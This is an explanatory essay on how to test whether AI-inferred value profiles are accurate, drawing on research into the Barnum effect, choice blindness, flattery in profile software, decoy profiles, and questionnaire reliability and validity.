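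The 89.1% who felt well represented by the process were not rating whether a card was accurate. A person can feel well represented because the chatbot seemed to listen patiently, she could edit the result, or she trusts that her opinion will count. Still, people seem to have liked the procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues also tried a method in which people vote on short statements, and the interviews scored better on every relevant survey question.

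The researchers also checked whether people who began with political or religious slogans felt less well represented by the values inferred from their interviews, and found no relationship. They take this as a sign that the interviews reach something more personal than slogans. That may be right, but almost everyone gave high ratings, so there was little variation to explain. The result would be the same if people were pleased with any polite summary of their views.

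The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, claims that participants agreed the cards expressed what they cared about better than their own first answers did. It gives no percentage for this, but 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. The report also warns that participants had judged only the process, since none of them had used a model trained on the results. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once the cards have consequences that some people dislike.

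Even a perfectly accurate card would differ slightly from a personal value profile, because participants were thinking about how ChatGPT should treat a stranger. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person. Ines might want ChatGPT to stay neutral about whether a mother should accept a promotion, but have strong views about the same choice in her own life.

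### Which question to ask

Each format gives Ines a different way to be wrong, or to be right without the assistant finding out.

| Question | What the answer can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| "How accurate is this profile, from 1 to 5?" | Her overall impression | Specific errors, missing subjects, and whether she would rate any flattering profile as highly |
| "How much does this answer sound like you?" | Whether the software captures something recognizable | Whether she is judging the opinion or the tone |
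| "Which of these two profiles describes you better?" | Which one she prefers when she doesn't know the source | Whether either of them is any good |
| "Is this line right, and if not, what should it be?" | Which claims are wrong, and by how much | Whether the explanation talked her into agreeing |
| "Would you approve this text after editing it?" | Whether she accepts the wording | Conditions that she mentioned but the text leaves out |

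Having Ines review her profile line by line is the most informative method, because it produces corrections that her assistant can use. It is also slow, and it gives the assistant the most opportunities to influence her. The order of the questions can reduce this influence. Before showing her any explanations, the assistant could ask her to choose between her profile and another plausible one, without telling her which is hers. It could then ask about each subject, such as how often her career comes before her family, without revealing its own estimate, and let her answer "only at work" or "I don't know".

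The assistant should show a person its estimate, and the messages behind it, only after she has answered the question herself. If she then changes her answer, the assistant should keep both versions and ask her why. "I misread the question" is a good reason to discard the old answer, but "I suppose that's true" is not, at least until she has had a few days to think about it.

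## Why people accept profiles that are wrong, and how to test for it

The best-known evidence that people will approve a description that isn't really about them comes from a class taught by psychologist Bertram Forer. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how 39 students filled in his questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality description with their name on it. All 39 descriptions were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book.

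The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the description revealed their basic characteristics. The average rating was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave the description a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of its 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 as true.

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" | 38 | 0 | 1 |
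| "You prefer a certain amount of change and variety" | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| "You pride yourself as an independent thinker" | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| "Security is one of your major goals in life" | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic" | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Several of these statements could appear in a value profile. Change and security are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, but at least 26 students must have accepted both. They could do so without contradiction because most people want some of each. Forer argued that people differ much more in the relative strength of their traits than in which traits they have. A profile that lists both career and family among Ines's values is therefore true of her and of nearly everyone she works with.

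Forer is a little unfair to call the students gullible. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, object that people accept many such statements because the statements fit. The students' real mistake was to conclude that the questionnaire worked. All but one of them rated it 4 or 5, and these ratings had no significant relationship to how many statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and rated the description 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Ines could make the same mistake if she approved a few obvious sentences about herself and then trusted the assistant to plan her year.

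### Statements that fit almost everyone

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. Dickson and Kelly list the kinds of statement that produce it: vague, covering both possibilities ("cheerful, but sometimes depressed"), typical of the person's group, or flattering. In several experiments, people also rated a general description as more accurate when the experimenter told them it was written specifically for them. People given an AI-made profile are always told this too, which may lead them to overrate its accuracy.

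People can recognize that a description is general if someone asks whether it would also fit others. Roger Greene found that students rated a general description as accurate but realized that it would fit their classmates just as well. In a later experiment, he and Harris gave students a general description, their real results from a personality test, and the reverse of those results. The students rated the general description as the most accurate and the least specific to them. Anyone who compared profile-writing programs by asking users only about accuracy could therefore choose the one that used the least information about them. It would help to ask Ines whether the profile describes her better than it describes her colleagues.

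The effect has already appeared with chatbots. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about using the chatbot DeepSeek for fortune-telling. Many users who took a clear position called its readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The posts are weak evidence of how common that opinion is, because people who get a dull or wrong reading rarely post about it, and sceptics don't ask for one.

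### Defending an answer one never gave

Forer's students accepted statements that were mostly true of them, whereas people in choice blindness experiments accept the false claim that they chose something they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the face they had rejected had.

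Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions, which matter more to people than a choice between two strangers' faces and are much closer to values. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some statements were general principles, and others were about current issues, for example that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off and exposed different wording. The statement now said that such monitoring should be permitted, but the participant's rating beside it was unchanged.

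Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, and 47% including those they reported when the experimenter explained the trick. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the discussions and found that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own position at least once.

Participants missed reversals even when they had strong opinions on the issue. They missed nearly a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, and the average unnoticed reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest. If Ines's profile reversed one of her opinions and presented it as her own answer, she might well explain to the assistant why she holds it.

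### How many people really fail to notice

The main objection to this research is that people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters told participants that some choices had been swapped and showed them all the pairs. They picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked only 3% of the others. If we count both kinds of report, they had noticed 92% of the swaps. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they didn't object to.

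Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but they remembered the swaps as well as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choices they hadn't made. So a person can give fluent reasons for an answer without believing it was theirs.

The proportion of people who notice a swap varies a great deal between studies. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment in Singapore and got a result close to the original. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants who were warned about swaps noticed them earlier, but not more often.

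| Study | What the experimenters changed | Noticed at the time | Noticed then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) | Choices between faces | 13% | 30% |
| Taya and colleagues | Choices between faces | 17% | |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | Decisions about whom the participant had seen | 19% | 61% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions | 41% | 47% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between photographs | 56% | 92% |

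Grassi and colleagues have good evidence that people can notice a change and say nothing, which weakens the broader claim that people don't know their own choices. Their result explains less about the moral survey, because Hall and colleagues also asked participants several times whether anything had seemed odd, and this revealed hardly any more reversals. The distinction matters less when someone is judging a profile, because the software records a "yes" whether the person was fooled or only being polite. But it does affect the remedy. If people notice mistakes and keep quiet, the assistant can tell them that some of its claims are probably wrong and ask them to point those out.

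Accepting a wrong profile can also change a person. In a 1974 experiment described by Dickson and Kelly, people who read an astrological profile calling them dominant then rated themselves as more dominant on a personality test. Taya and colleagues found that people came to prefer the picture they had wrongly received, although this lasted for minutes rather than days or weeks. Hall and colleagues found that reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. So if Ines still agrees with her profile an hour later, the profile may have been right, or she may have adjusted to it.

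### Swapped choices in training data

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick in the kind of task that produces human feedback for chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and had to explain some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. Workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the worker praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

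This doesn't mean that 91% of such labels are wrong, because in normal work the platform stores the worker's choice without swapping it. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the worker explicitly said so, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. A more likely explanation is that many workers didn't care which answer was better. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

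To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu reversed some labels before training reward models. Reversing 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average margin by which the model preferred the better answer. The usual accuracy test barely detects this damage at first. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Nobody knows what share of real labels is this unreliable, so the experiment shows that such damage is possible but doesn't show how much occurs in practice.

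### Flattery, explanations and trust in the machine

Dickson and Kelly found that people accept favorable descriptions more readily than unfavorable ones in nearly every study that tested it. Vanity is only part of the reason. They point out that making a statement more flattering can also change how many people it is true of. More people are kind than cruel, so "you are kind" is the safer guess. With chatbots, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people judged made-up predictions about themselves to be more valid, personal and reliable when the predictions were positive.

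Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, show how this can happen with a system designed to be accurate. Their software read 90 days of workplace messages and meeting transcripts from each of 20 employees, then scored each employee on a questionnaire about communication style rather than values. The employees answered the same questionnaire before they saw the software's scores and the messages behind them.

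The software rated nearly everyone as well organized. Its scores for "structuredness" were 1.4 points higher than the employees' own on a five-point scale, and employees who considered themselves more structured did not tend to get higher scores (the correlation was −0.16). Yet this part of the profile impressed people. One employee liked being told that his or her stories always have a logical structure. Another looked at the examples and decided, "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself". That may be true, but the software's rating is not evidence for it, even with real quotations attached, because nearly everyone got a similar rating.

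It also gave flattering scores when it had no evidence. If it found no example of someone being angry, it assigned the lowest rating for anger. Employees agreed with this rating, and one called it "very reflective of me". Most people are polite at work, so the default was a safe guess, but it wasn't based on evidence about the individual.

Explanations make such guesses harder to dismiss. The doctoral student in the study by Yun and colleagues gave up his own answer about national security after reading a confident sentence based on his silence. Shang and colleagues' employees were more stubborn. In 215 reviews, an employee disagreed with the software and reached a clear decision:

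- in 142, the employee kept their own rating;
- in 42, they settled on something in between;
- in 31, they adopted the software's rating.

People moved towards the software's scores about a third of the time. Some had good reasons, such as remembering a meeting in which they had been tense. To find out how much the explanations contributed, researchers would have to write equally polished explanations for scores they knew to be wrong, and count how many people accepted those scores.

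The evidence that people defer to a machine simply because it is a machine is fairly weak. In several experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers told people that a computer had scored their test or written their description, and this made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the description was. But those computers produced printouts, whereas a chatbot can quote people's own messages back to them and answer objections, so the old results may not apply to it.

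### Rejecting a profile that is right

If people prefer flattering descriptions, some will also reject accurate ones that they don't like. Harris and Greene's students, for example, rated a general description as more accurate than their own test results. In another study that Dickson and Kelly review, people with a strong need for approval were more likely than others to accept favorable descriptions and less likely to accept unfavorable ones. People also take criticism better from someone of high status, so Ines might accept a sentence from a therapist that she would reject from an office assistant.

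Sometimes a person rejects a description that she knows fits her behavior. One employee in Shang and colleagues' study agreed that the messages looked structured, but said, "not really who I am. It's about how I want to be presented." This is a fair objection to a profile of the person, though not to a profile of how she writes at work. Similarly, Ines could reject "career comes first" because she is ashamed of how she spends her weeks, or because she thinks how she spends them doesn't reflect what she values.

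If the assistant treats every indignant "no" as proof that the profile is right about something sensitive, no answer can count against the profile. It is better to test whether users are reacting to the tone of a sentence by changing the tone and keeping the claim. The assistant could tell some users "you are devoted to your work, even when it takes time away from your family" and others "you let your family down for your work". If many more people accept the first sentence, they are judging the compliment along with the claim, and the assistant should word the claim more neutrally.

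### What a "yes" is worth

None of these experiments tells us how often Ines in particular would accept a mistake. Testers can estimate it for people like her with decoys, profiles that they know belong to somebody else or are wrong. Suppose 80% of people accept their own profile. This sounds good until the testers show the same people a stranger's profile and 60% accept that too. The likelihood ratio compares the two figures:

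P(yes | own profile) / P(yes | stranger's profile) = 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33

Suppose the assistant has mixed up two files, and there is a 50% chance that the profile on Ines's screen is hers. If she says "yes", the odds that it is hers rise from 1:1 to 1.33:1, so the probability rises from 50% to 57% (1.33 / 2.33). A "no" would be more useful because its likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, which would lower the probability to 33%.

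Psychologists also use a measure called sensitivity, or d′, which separates people's ability to tell the profiles apart from their general willingness to agree. The function z converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

A d′ of 0 would mean people can't tell the profiles apart. For comparison, Grassi and colleagues' participants had a d′ of about 2.7 when they picked out the swapped photographs. A more critical group that accepted 40% of their own profiles and 20% of strangers' would also have a d′ of 0.59. But a "yes" from that group has a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the probability to 67%. An assistant that encourages people to object can make their approval more informative even if they don't get better at recognizing themselves, although their objections then become less informative.

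If the usual assumptions behind d′ hold, people with a d′ of 0.59 who see both profiles side by side will pick their own about 66% of the time. A small study could easily miss this. With 20 participants, the difference between 80% and 60% is four people. Testers comparing separate groups would need roughly 80 people in each to detect that difference reliably.

The calculation shows only whether a profile contains something specific to Ines, not whether everything in it is true. She may recognize her own profile from one accurate sentence about her daughter and overlook three mistakes.

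### Why an opposite profile is too easy to reject

The result depends heavily on the decoy. These acceptance rates are invented, but they are in the order one would expect if 80% of people accept their own profile.

| Decoy | Share who accept it | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Chance that the profile is hers after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description that suits almost anyone | 80% | 1 | 50% |
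| The profile of a similar stranger | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| The profile of a random stranger | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| The opposite of her own profile | 10% | 8 | 89% |

Comparing a profile with its opposite makes a system look most accurate, but the system could get that result without learning anything about any user. Suppose it gives everyone the same profile, based on the average person, with high scores for kindness and independence and a low score for power. The opposite profile then describes someone who wants power and cares little about kindness or independence. Nearly everyone would choose the average profile over this one, so the system would appear to have inferred their values correctly.

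Showing Ines her profile alongside one made for a similar stranger prevents this. If the software writes the same thing about everyone, she can't tell the two apart. She can recognize hers only by details that distinguish her from another woman of her age with the same kind of job and a child. These details matter most for an assistant that has to decide between her career and her family.

Some evidence suggests that people can pick out their own profile when it has real content. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students received a true and a bogus summary from a standard personality test, and a true and a bogus one from an astrological chart. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew which were true. The students picked their real personality summary more often than chance, but not their real astrological one, even though their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both.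 Ratings alone could have missed this difference between the two methods.

Testers also need to measure how closely the decoy matches the person's own profile. *Maling av personlighet* (2005), a Norwegian article on personality measurement, describes a study in which people saw an arbitrary profile and took the test afterwards. The closer a score in the arbitrary profile was to their own, the more they agreed with it. People who know themselves reasonably well should respond this way, so accepting a stranger's profile isn't always an error, because the stranger may share Ines's values. Testers could use profiles from several strangers who differ from her by different amounts and check whether acceptance falls as the difference grows. They would measure the difference from what Ines and the strangers each said before seeing a profile.

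### Making the test fair and the statements risky

A decoy works only if the values it describes are all that distinguish it from the real profile. Both profiles need the same length, tone and amount of flattery, and neither should include details that identify its owner, such as a daughter or a job title. The person running the test shouldn't know which profile is real. People are more likely to accept a description they're told is about them, so testers should either label every profile "yours" or label none of them, and explain any deception afterwards.

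Each sentence in the profile should also be one that many people would reject. Hardly anyone would disagree with "You care about your family and your career". "You would turn down a promotion if it meant missing dinner with your daughter three times a week" could easily be wrong about Ines, so her agreement means more. Forer also concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole description than when they judge its statements one at a time.

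Specific wording isn't enough if people understand a word differently from its meaning in the test. *Your NEO summary* compared people's ratings of single statements with their scores on a personality test. The correlation was 0.78 for a statement about being very extroverted. For one about being very open to experience, it was −0.06, so people's agreement with that statement was almost unrelated to their openness scores.

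Testers can also plant errors in Ines's real profile. Suppose it has 20 lines and they reverse four, for example by changing "you would rather be respected than liked" to "you would rather be liked than respected". They tell her that some lines are wrong, but not how many. If she objects to two of the four, she has caught half the planted errors. If she also objects to three untouched lines, a rough estimate is that six untouched lines are wrong and she has missed three of them.

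The estimate assumes that she never objects to a correct line and that the software's own mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones. They are probably harder to spot, because software tends to make plausible mistakes, so the true number could well be higher. Four planted errors are very few for judging one person, so testers would do better to combine results from many users. Afterwards, they have to show Ines which lines they changed and restore the originals, or she may leave with an opinion they made up.

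## Comparing the model with what people said before they saw it

A profile can't flatter or persuade someone who hasn't seen it. If Ines writes on Monday that she is more ambitious with her manager than with her friends, and the assistant first shows her its estimate on Tuesday, the estimate can't have influenced her answer. The two may agree because she really is like that, because both reflect the same stereotype, or by chance.

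An earlier answer also shows when someone has changed their mind. One participant in the study by Koo and colleagues said that some of his results were "Completely opposite of what I answered those questions". After reading the messages behind them, he said he couldn't dispute the logic. That response would have looked like a success for the software if the researchers had asked him only at the end, but they had also asked him beforehand, so they could count the mismatch.

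### A profile for each relationship

Koo and colleagues built their system, Value Faces, to show how the values a person expresses differ from one relationship to another. They recruited 18 people, mostly students, with a median age of 19.5. Each uploaded between three and seven chat logs from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and iMessage, for a total of 79. Each log covered one relationship, either with a single person or with a group. The software processes a log in four steps:

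1. It splits the log into conversations, starting a new one whenever more than two hours pass between messages.
2. Google's Gemma 3 rates how strongly the user expresses each of the ten values on Schwartz's older list, from 1 (acts against it) to 5 (expresses it strongly). If a conversation contains no evidence about a value, Gemma marks it "no data".
3. Gemma also estimates, from 0 to 100, how revealing the whole conversation is and how much evidence it contains for each value.
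4. The software averages the ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to revealing conversations and clear evidence.

In early tests, Gemma often gave a rating of 1 when it should have chosen "no data". 1s made up 38% of its ratings, compared with 3.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had found no evidence in about 70% of the cases Gemma rated 1, so Gemma was treating a lack of evidence as opposition. Clearer instructions cut the number of 1s by about half. Having the "no data" option is still an improvement over the study by Yun and colleagues, whose software had to score every portrait.

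The weight of conversation i for value k is

wᵢₖ = [(1 − α) + α · insightᵢ / 100] · confidenceᵢₖ / 100

and the relationship's score for that value is the weighted average of the ratings sᵢₖ:

s̄ₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ sᵢₖ / Σᵢ wᵢₖ

Koo and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the most revealing conversation counts five times as much as the least revealing one if the evidence for the value is equally clear. Suppose Ines has a long talk with her manager about her future, and Gemma rates it 5 for achievement, with an insight score of 90 and a confidence of 80. Their short exchange about a meeting gets a 2, with an insight score of 20 and a confidence of 30. The weights are 0.74 and 0.11, so her achievement score with her manager is 4.6, while a plain average would be 3.5.

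The researchers chose 0.8 because pilot participants found the resulting profiles closer to their own view of each relationship. That choice tuned the system slightly towards agreement with users before the main study began.

### What participants said beforehand

Before seeing any results, participants rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my roommate", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The software chose which values and relationships to ask about but put the two relationships in random order. The wording therefore didn't reveal what the software had inferred, and someone who agreed with every statement would have matched its inferences only about half the time.

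Koo and colleagues compared the 174 answers with the differences that the software had inferred. They measured each difference in standard deviations:

d = (average rating in relationship X − average rating in relationship Y) / pooled standard deviation

For each increase of 1 in d, the odds of a higher answer rose by a factor of 1.78 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.23). A participant with a 50% chance of agreeing when the software estimates no difference would have a 64% chance when d is 1 and a 76% chance when d is 2. Of the answers that weren't neutral, 71.2% matched the direction of the software's estimate.

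That is clearly better than guessing, which would give 50%. But participants disagreed with the direction the software inferred in more than a quarter of these cases, even though the questions covered the differences it estimated to be largest. A participant with four chat logs has six pairs of relationships and ten values, which makes 60 possible comparisons. The software kept the statistically significant ones and used the ten largest for the questions.

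Koo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people are poor judges of subtle differences in how they come across. If a participant's answer conflicts with the software's output on a tiny difference, nobody can tell which is wrong. This is a good reason to start with large differences, but the dashboard shows users every value, including those on which two relationships barely differ. The questions covered only differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations, so the 71.2% is not evidence about smaller ones.

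Common knowledge may also explain some of the agreement. Most people would guess, without reading any messages, that a student shows more achievement toward an adviser than toward friends. The software hid the names in the chats, but Gemma could often infer from the text who was an adviser and who was a friend. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions to strangers who know only each person's role. If the strangers also matched participants' answers about 70% of the time, the messages would have contributed very little to the agreement.

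### Recognizing a relationship from a conversation

The other test didn't depend on participants' opinions. Koo and colleagues set aside 30% of the conversations, built a profile of each relationship from the rest, and had the software assign each held-out conversation to the relationship with the most similar profile. The software was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and it beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. The researchers correctly describe this as twice the odds of guessing, but that is easy to misread, because the accuracy was only 1.6 times chance.

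The result shows that the profiles contain something specific to each relationship, but that something may not be values. For example, one participant belonged to a Discord group for finishing video games as fast as possible. The software found a lot of achievement there, but it could have recognized those conversations by their subject. Gemma also reads the other person's messages for context, so how that person talks may affect the user's ratings. Participants' earlier answers are better evidence about values because in them participants name a particular value and say where they show more of it.

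### One person with several profiles

If Ines scores 4.6 for achievement with her manager and 2.4 with her sister, a single profile would put her at about 3.5, which describes neither relationship. One student in the study led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led than in the other. He attributed the difference to his role, since only the first project required him to direct people.

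*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* found a similar problem with questionnaires. The researchers collected value questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and also asked which values should come first in concrete situations. The questionnaire profiles predicted these priorities only weakly, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another. An assistant that has Ines's general ranking of values could therefore still misjudge her priorities when she asks about her mother's care.

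However, people can express a value differently without holding it differently. One participant said he values achievement "way more than I expressed in conversations". Another thought the values that varied between her relationships described how she treats people, while those that stayed the same described her. Koo and colleagues agree that their profiles don't estimate a person's underlying values, and they don't treat any profile as more authentic than the others.

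This position is reasonable, but it makes the profiles harder to test. If Ines rates achievement highly in a questionnaire and shows little of it in family chats, both results can be right, so the questionnaire can't show that the family profile is wrong. A prior self-report is a useful check only if it concerns the same thing as the profile, so the researchers asked about specific pairs of relationships.

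Even then, people may mean different things by the same word. One participant said his friendship would be better if he and his friend were "less benevolent towards each other", because they show affection by teasing. For him, a falling benevolence score could mean the friendship was going well. The logs also leave out much of what happens in a relationship. Another participant texts his peers but calls his father about anything important, so the software would have had little information about him as a son.

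### How consistent the questionnaires are

Koo and colleagues asked each question only once, so it's unclear how much chance affected the answers. Researchers know more about Schwartz's questionnaire. They usually measure its reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form depends on the number of portraits for a value, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄:

alpha = k · r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) · r̄)

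If the three portraits for a value have an average correlation of 0.44, alpha is 0.70, which is the average alpha Schwartz and Cieciuch found for the 19 values.

Random errors in a questionnaire limit how well anything else can agree with it. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, known as the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

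Even a perfect profile's correlation with the questionnaire therefore could not exceed the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. The last column of the table gives this limit, calculated from the alphas that Schwartz and Cieciuch report.

| Questionnaire | What it scores | Average alpha | Highest correlation a perfect profile could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR, 57 portraits | Four broad groups of values | 0.84 | 0.92 |
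| PVQ-RR | Ten values | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| PVQ-RR | 19 values | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| PVQ-RR | Achievement alone | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| PVQ-RR | Humility alone | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Older version, 40 portraits | Ten values | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| European Social Survey version, 21 portraits | Ten values | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Achievement is the value closest to Ines's career, and the questionnaire measures it less consistently than most other values. Two of its three portraits, about being ambitious and being successful, are closer in meaning to each other than to the third, which is about having one's achievements recognized. Replacing the third with another portrait about success would probably raise alpha, but the questionnaire would then cover less of what achievement means. Alpha also doesn't measure whether Ines would give the same answers next month.

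### Correcting for random error

In the study by Yun and colleagues, the questionnaire scores and the scores inferred from chats had a correlation of about 0.58. Suppose the questionnaire's reliability was 0.78 and that of the inferred scores was 0.72. The corrected correlation would be

0.58 / √(0.78 × 0.72) = 0.77

This suggests that random error hides a good deal of agreement. But it is only an illustration, because both reliabilities are assumptions and the result depends heavily on them. With humility's reliability of 0.47 instead of 0.78, the formula gives 1.00, or perfect agreement, so a poor questionnaire can make the software look excellent.

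The formula also doesn't quite fit these data, because it applies to ordinary correlations and the 0.58 is a rank correlation that compares whole sets of scores. Part of the 0.58 may come from nearly everyone rating kindness above power, whereas alpha concerns differences between people on a single value.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If Ines likes to appear driven, she may exaggerate her ambition both in the questionnaire and in her chats. This shared exaggeration raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

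The reliability of the software's scores is also hard to establish. When Koo and colleagues ran Gemma repeatedly on the same chats, its average profiles were almost identical, but a program can make the same mistake every time. Comparing profiles from two different months of Ines's chats would be more useful. Even a sound correction wouldn't remove any of the random errors from the profile on her screen.

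### Answering habits and ideals

Some errors are systematic, such as a habit of rating almost everything highly. Subtracting each person's average rating from their scores corrects for this habit. Suppose Ines rates achievement 5 and caring 6, and averages 5.2 over all the portraits. A colleague rates them 3 and 4, and averages 3.2. Both end up with −0.2 for achievement and 0.8 for caring.

If Ines really does care more than her colleague about both work and family, this correction hides that difference. It also doesn't help much with people who avoid extremes, such as the participant who told Yun and colleagues that Koreans tend to pick middle answers. Her scores would still be close together after the subtraction, so her chart would look flatter than that of someone with the same priorities who uses the whole scale. The questions about Value Faces reduce the problem, because each participant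 compares two of her own relationships.

People may also describe who they would like to be. Yun and colleagues told participants to "answer based on who you are, not who you'd like to be", but they accept that the instruction doesn't remove this bias. With values, it isn't clear that the bias should be removed. If Ines says that family comes first, she may be trying to impress the researcher. She may also be sincerely stating a standard she often fails to meet, and by Taylor's account that standard is one of her values.

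Researchers could distinguish Ines's ideals from her conduct by asking how important her family is to her and, in another question, how much it influenced her decisions last month. A profile based on her chats should probably match the second answer better. If it matches only the second, the software may have described her conduct correctly but missed an ideal she holds.

### Whether a score measures the value it names

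Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this kind of problem in a 1955 article on what they called construct validity. Psychologists often want to measure something for which they have no definitive standard. Cronbach and Meehl proposed deriving many predictions from a theory of the thing being measured and checking whether the test results fit. For a measure of achievement, such predictions might be that ambitious people score higher, that scores rise when someone competes for a promotion, and that scores are unrelated to how much a person writes. A failed prediction could mean that the test is bad or that the theory is wrong.

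Koo and colleagues tested one prediction of this kind, that neighboring values on Schwartz's circle should tend to appear together and opposite values should not. In 5,869 conversations, the average correlation between Gemma's ratings fell steadily from 0.26 for neighbors to −0.17 for opposites. This fits the theory, but they had told Gemma to act as an assistant specializing in Schwartz's theory and given it his definitions. The ratings may therefore reflect the theory rather than a pattern in the conversations.

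Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a stricter requirement in 1959. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and they should agree more than measures of different traits do, even when a single method produced the measures of different traits. Without the second condition, a researcher could mistake a general impression for a specific measurement. For example, Ines may simply be more serious with her manager. She might then say that she shows more achievement there, and the software might give her higher scores for achievement, conformity and security alike.

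The study of Value Faces tests only the first condition. Researchers could test the second with the answers they already have, by checking whether participants' answers about achievement match the software's achievement scores more closely than they match its conformity scores.

### Whether people know what drives their choices

All these comparisons rely on people knowing something about their own values. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the processes behind their choices and mostly make up their explanations afterwards. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that these claims had gone too far, although he still held that people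 can't observe much of what their minds do.

The stocking study is weaker evidence about how well people know their values than about how well they explain their choices. Nobody valued a pair of stockings for being on the right, so a shopper could know exactly what she wanted from stockings and still not notice that position had influenced her choice.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested something closer to values. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table listed nine features of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated this from the choices, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding by a single feature.

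The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a study of movies, it was 0.57. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average of 0.44.

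Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, as an outsider could. To check this, the researchers showed all of one person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for describing the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't learn from looking at them.

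A student thesis by Farber (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Among 471 people who made 27 choices between foods, only 12.9% named the feature estimated to have mattered most in their choices. With nine features, guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and Morris and colleagues needed about 100 in simulations. The estimates may therefore have been wrong for some participants who named the right feature.

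The positive result also has limits. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, asked them about it immediately afterwards, and used tables that listed every feature. Ines could probably say how she weighed salary against hours in a list of job offers, but she may find it much harder to say how she has weighed her career against her family over the past five years, particularly if she would be ashamed of the answer.

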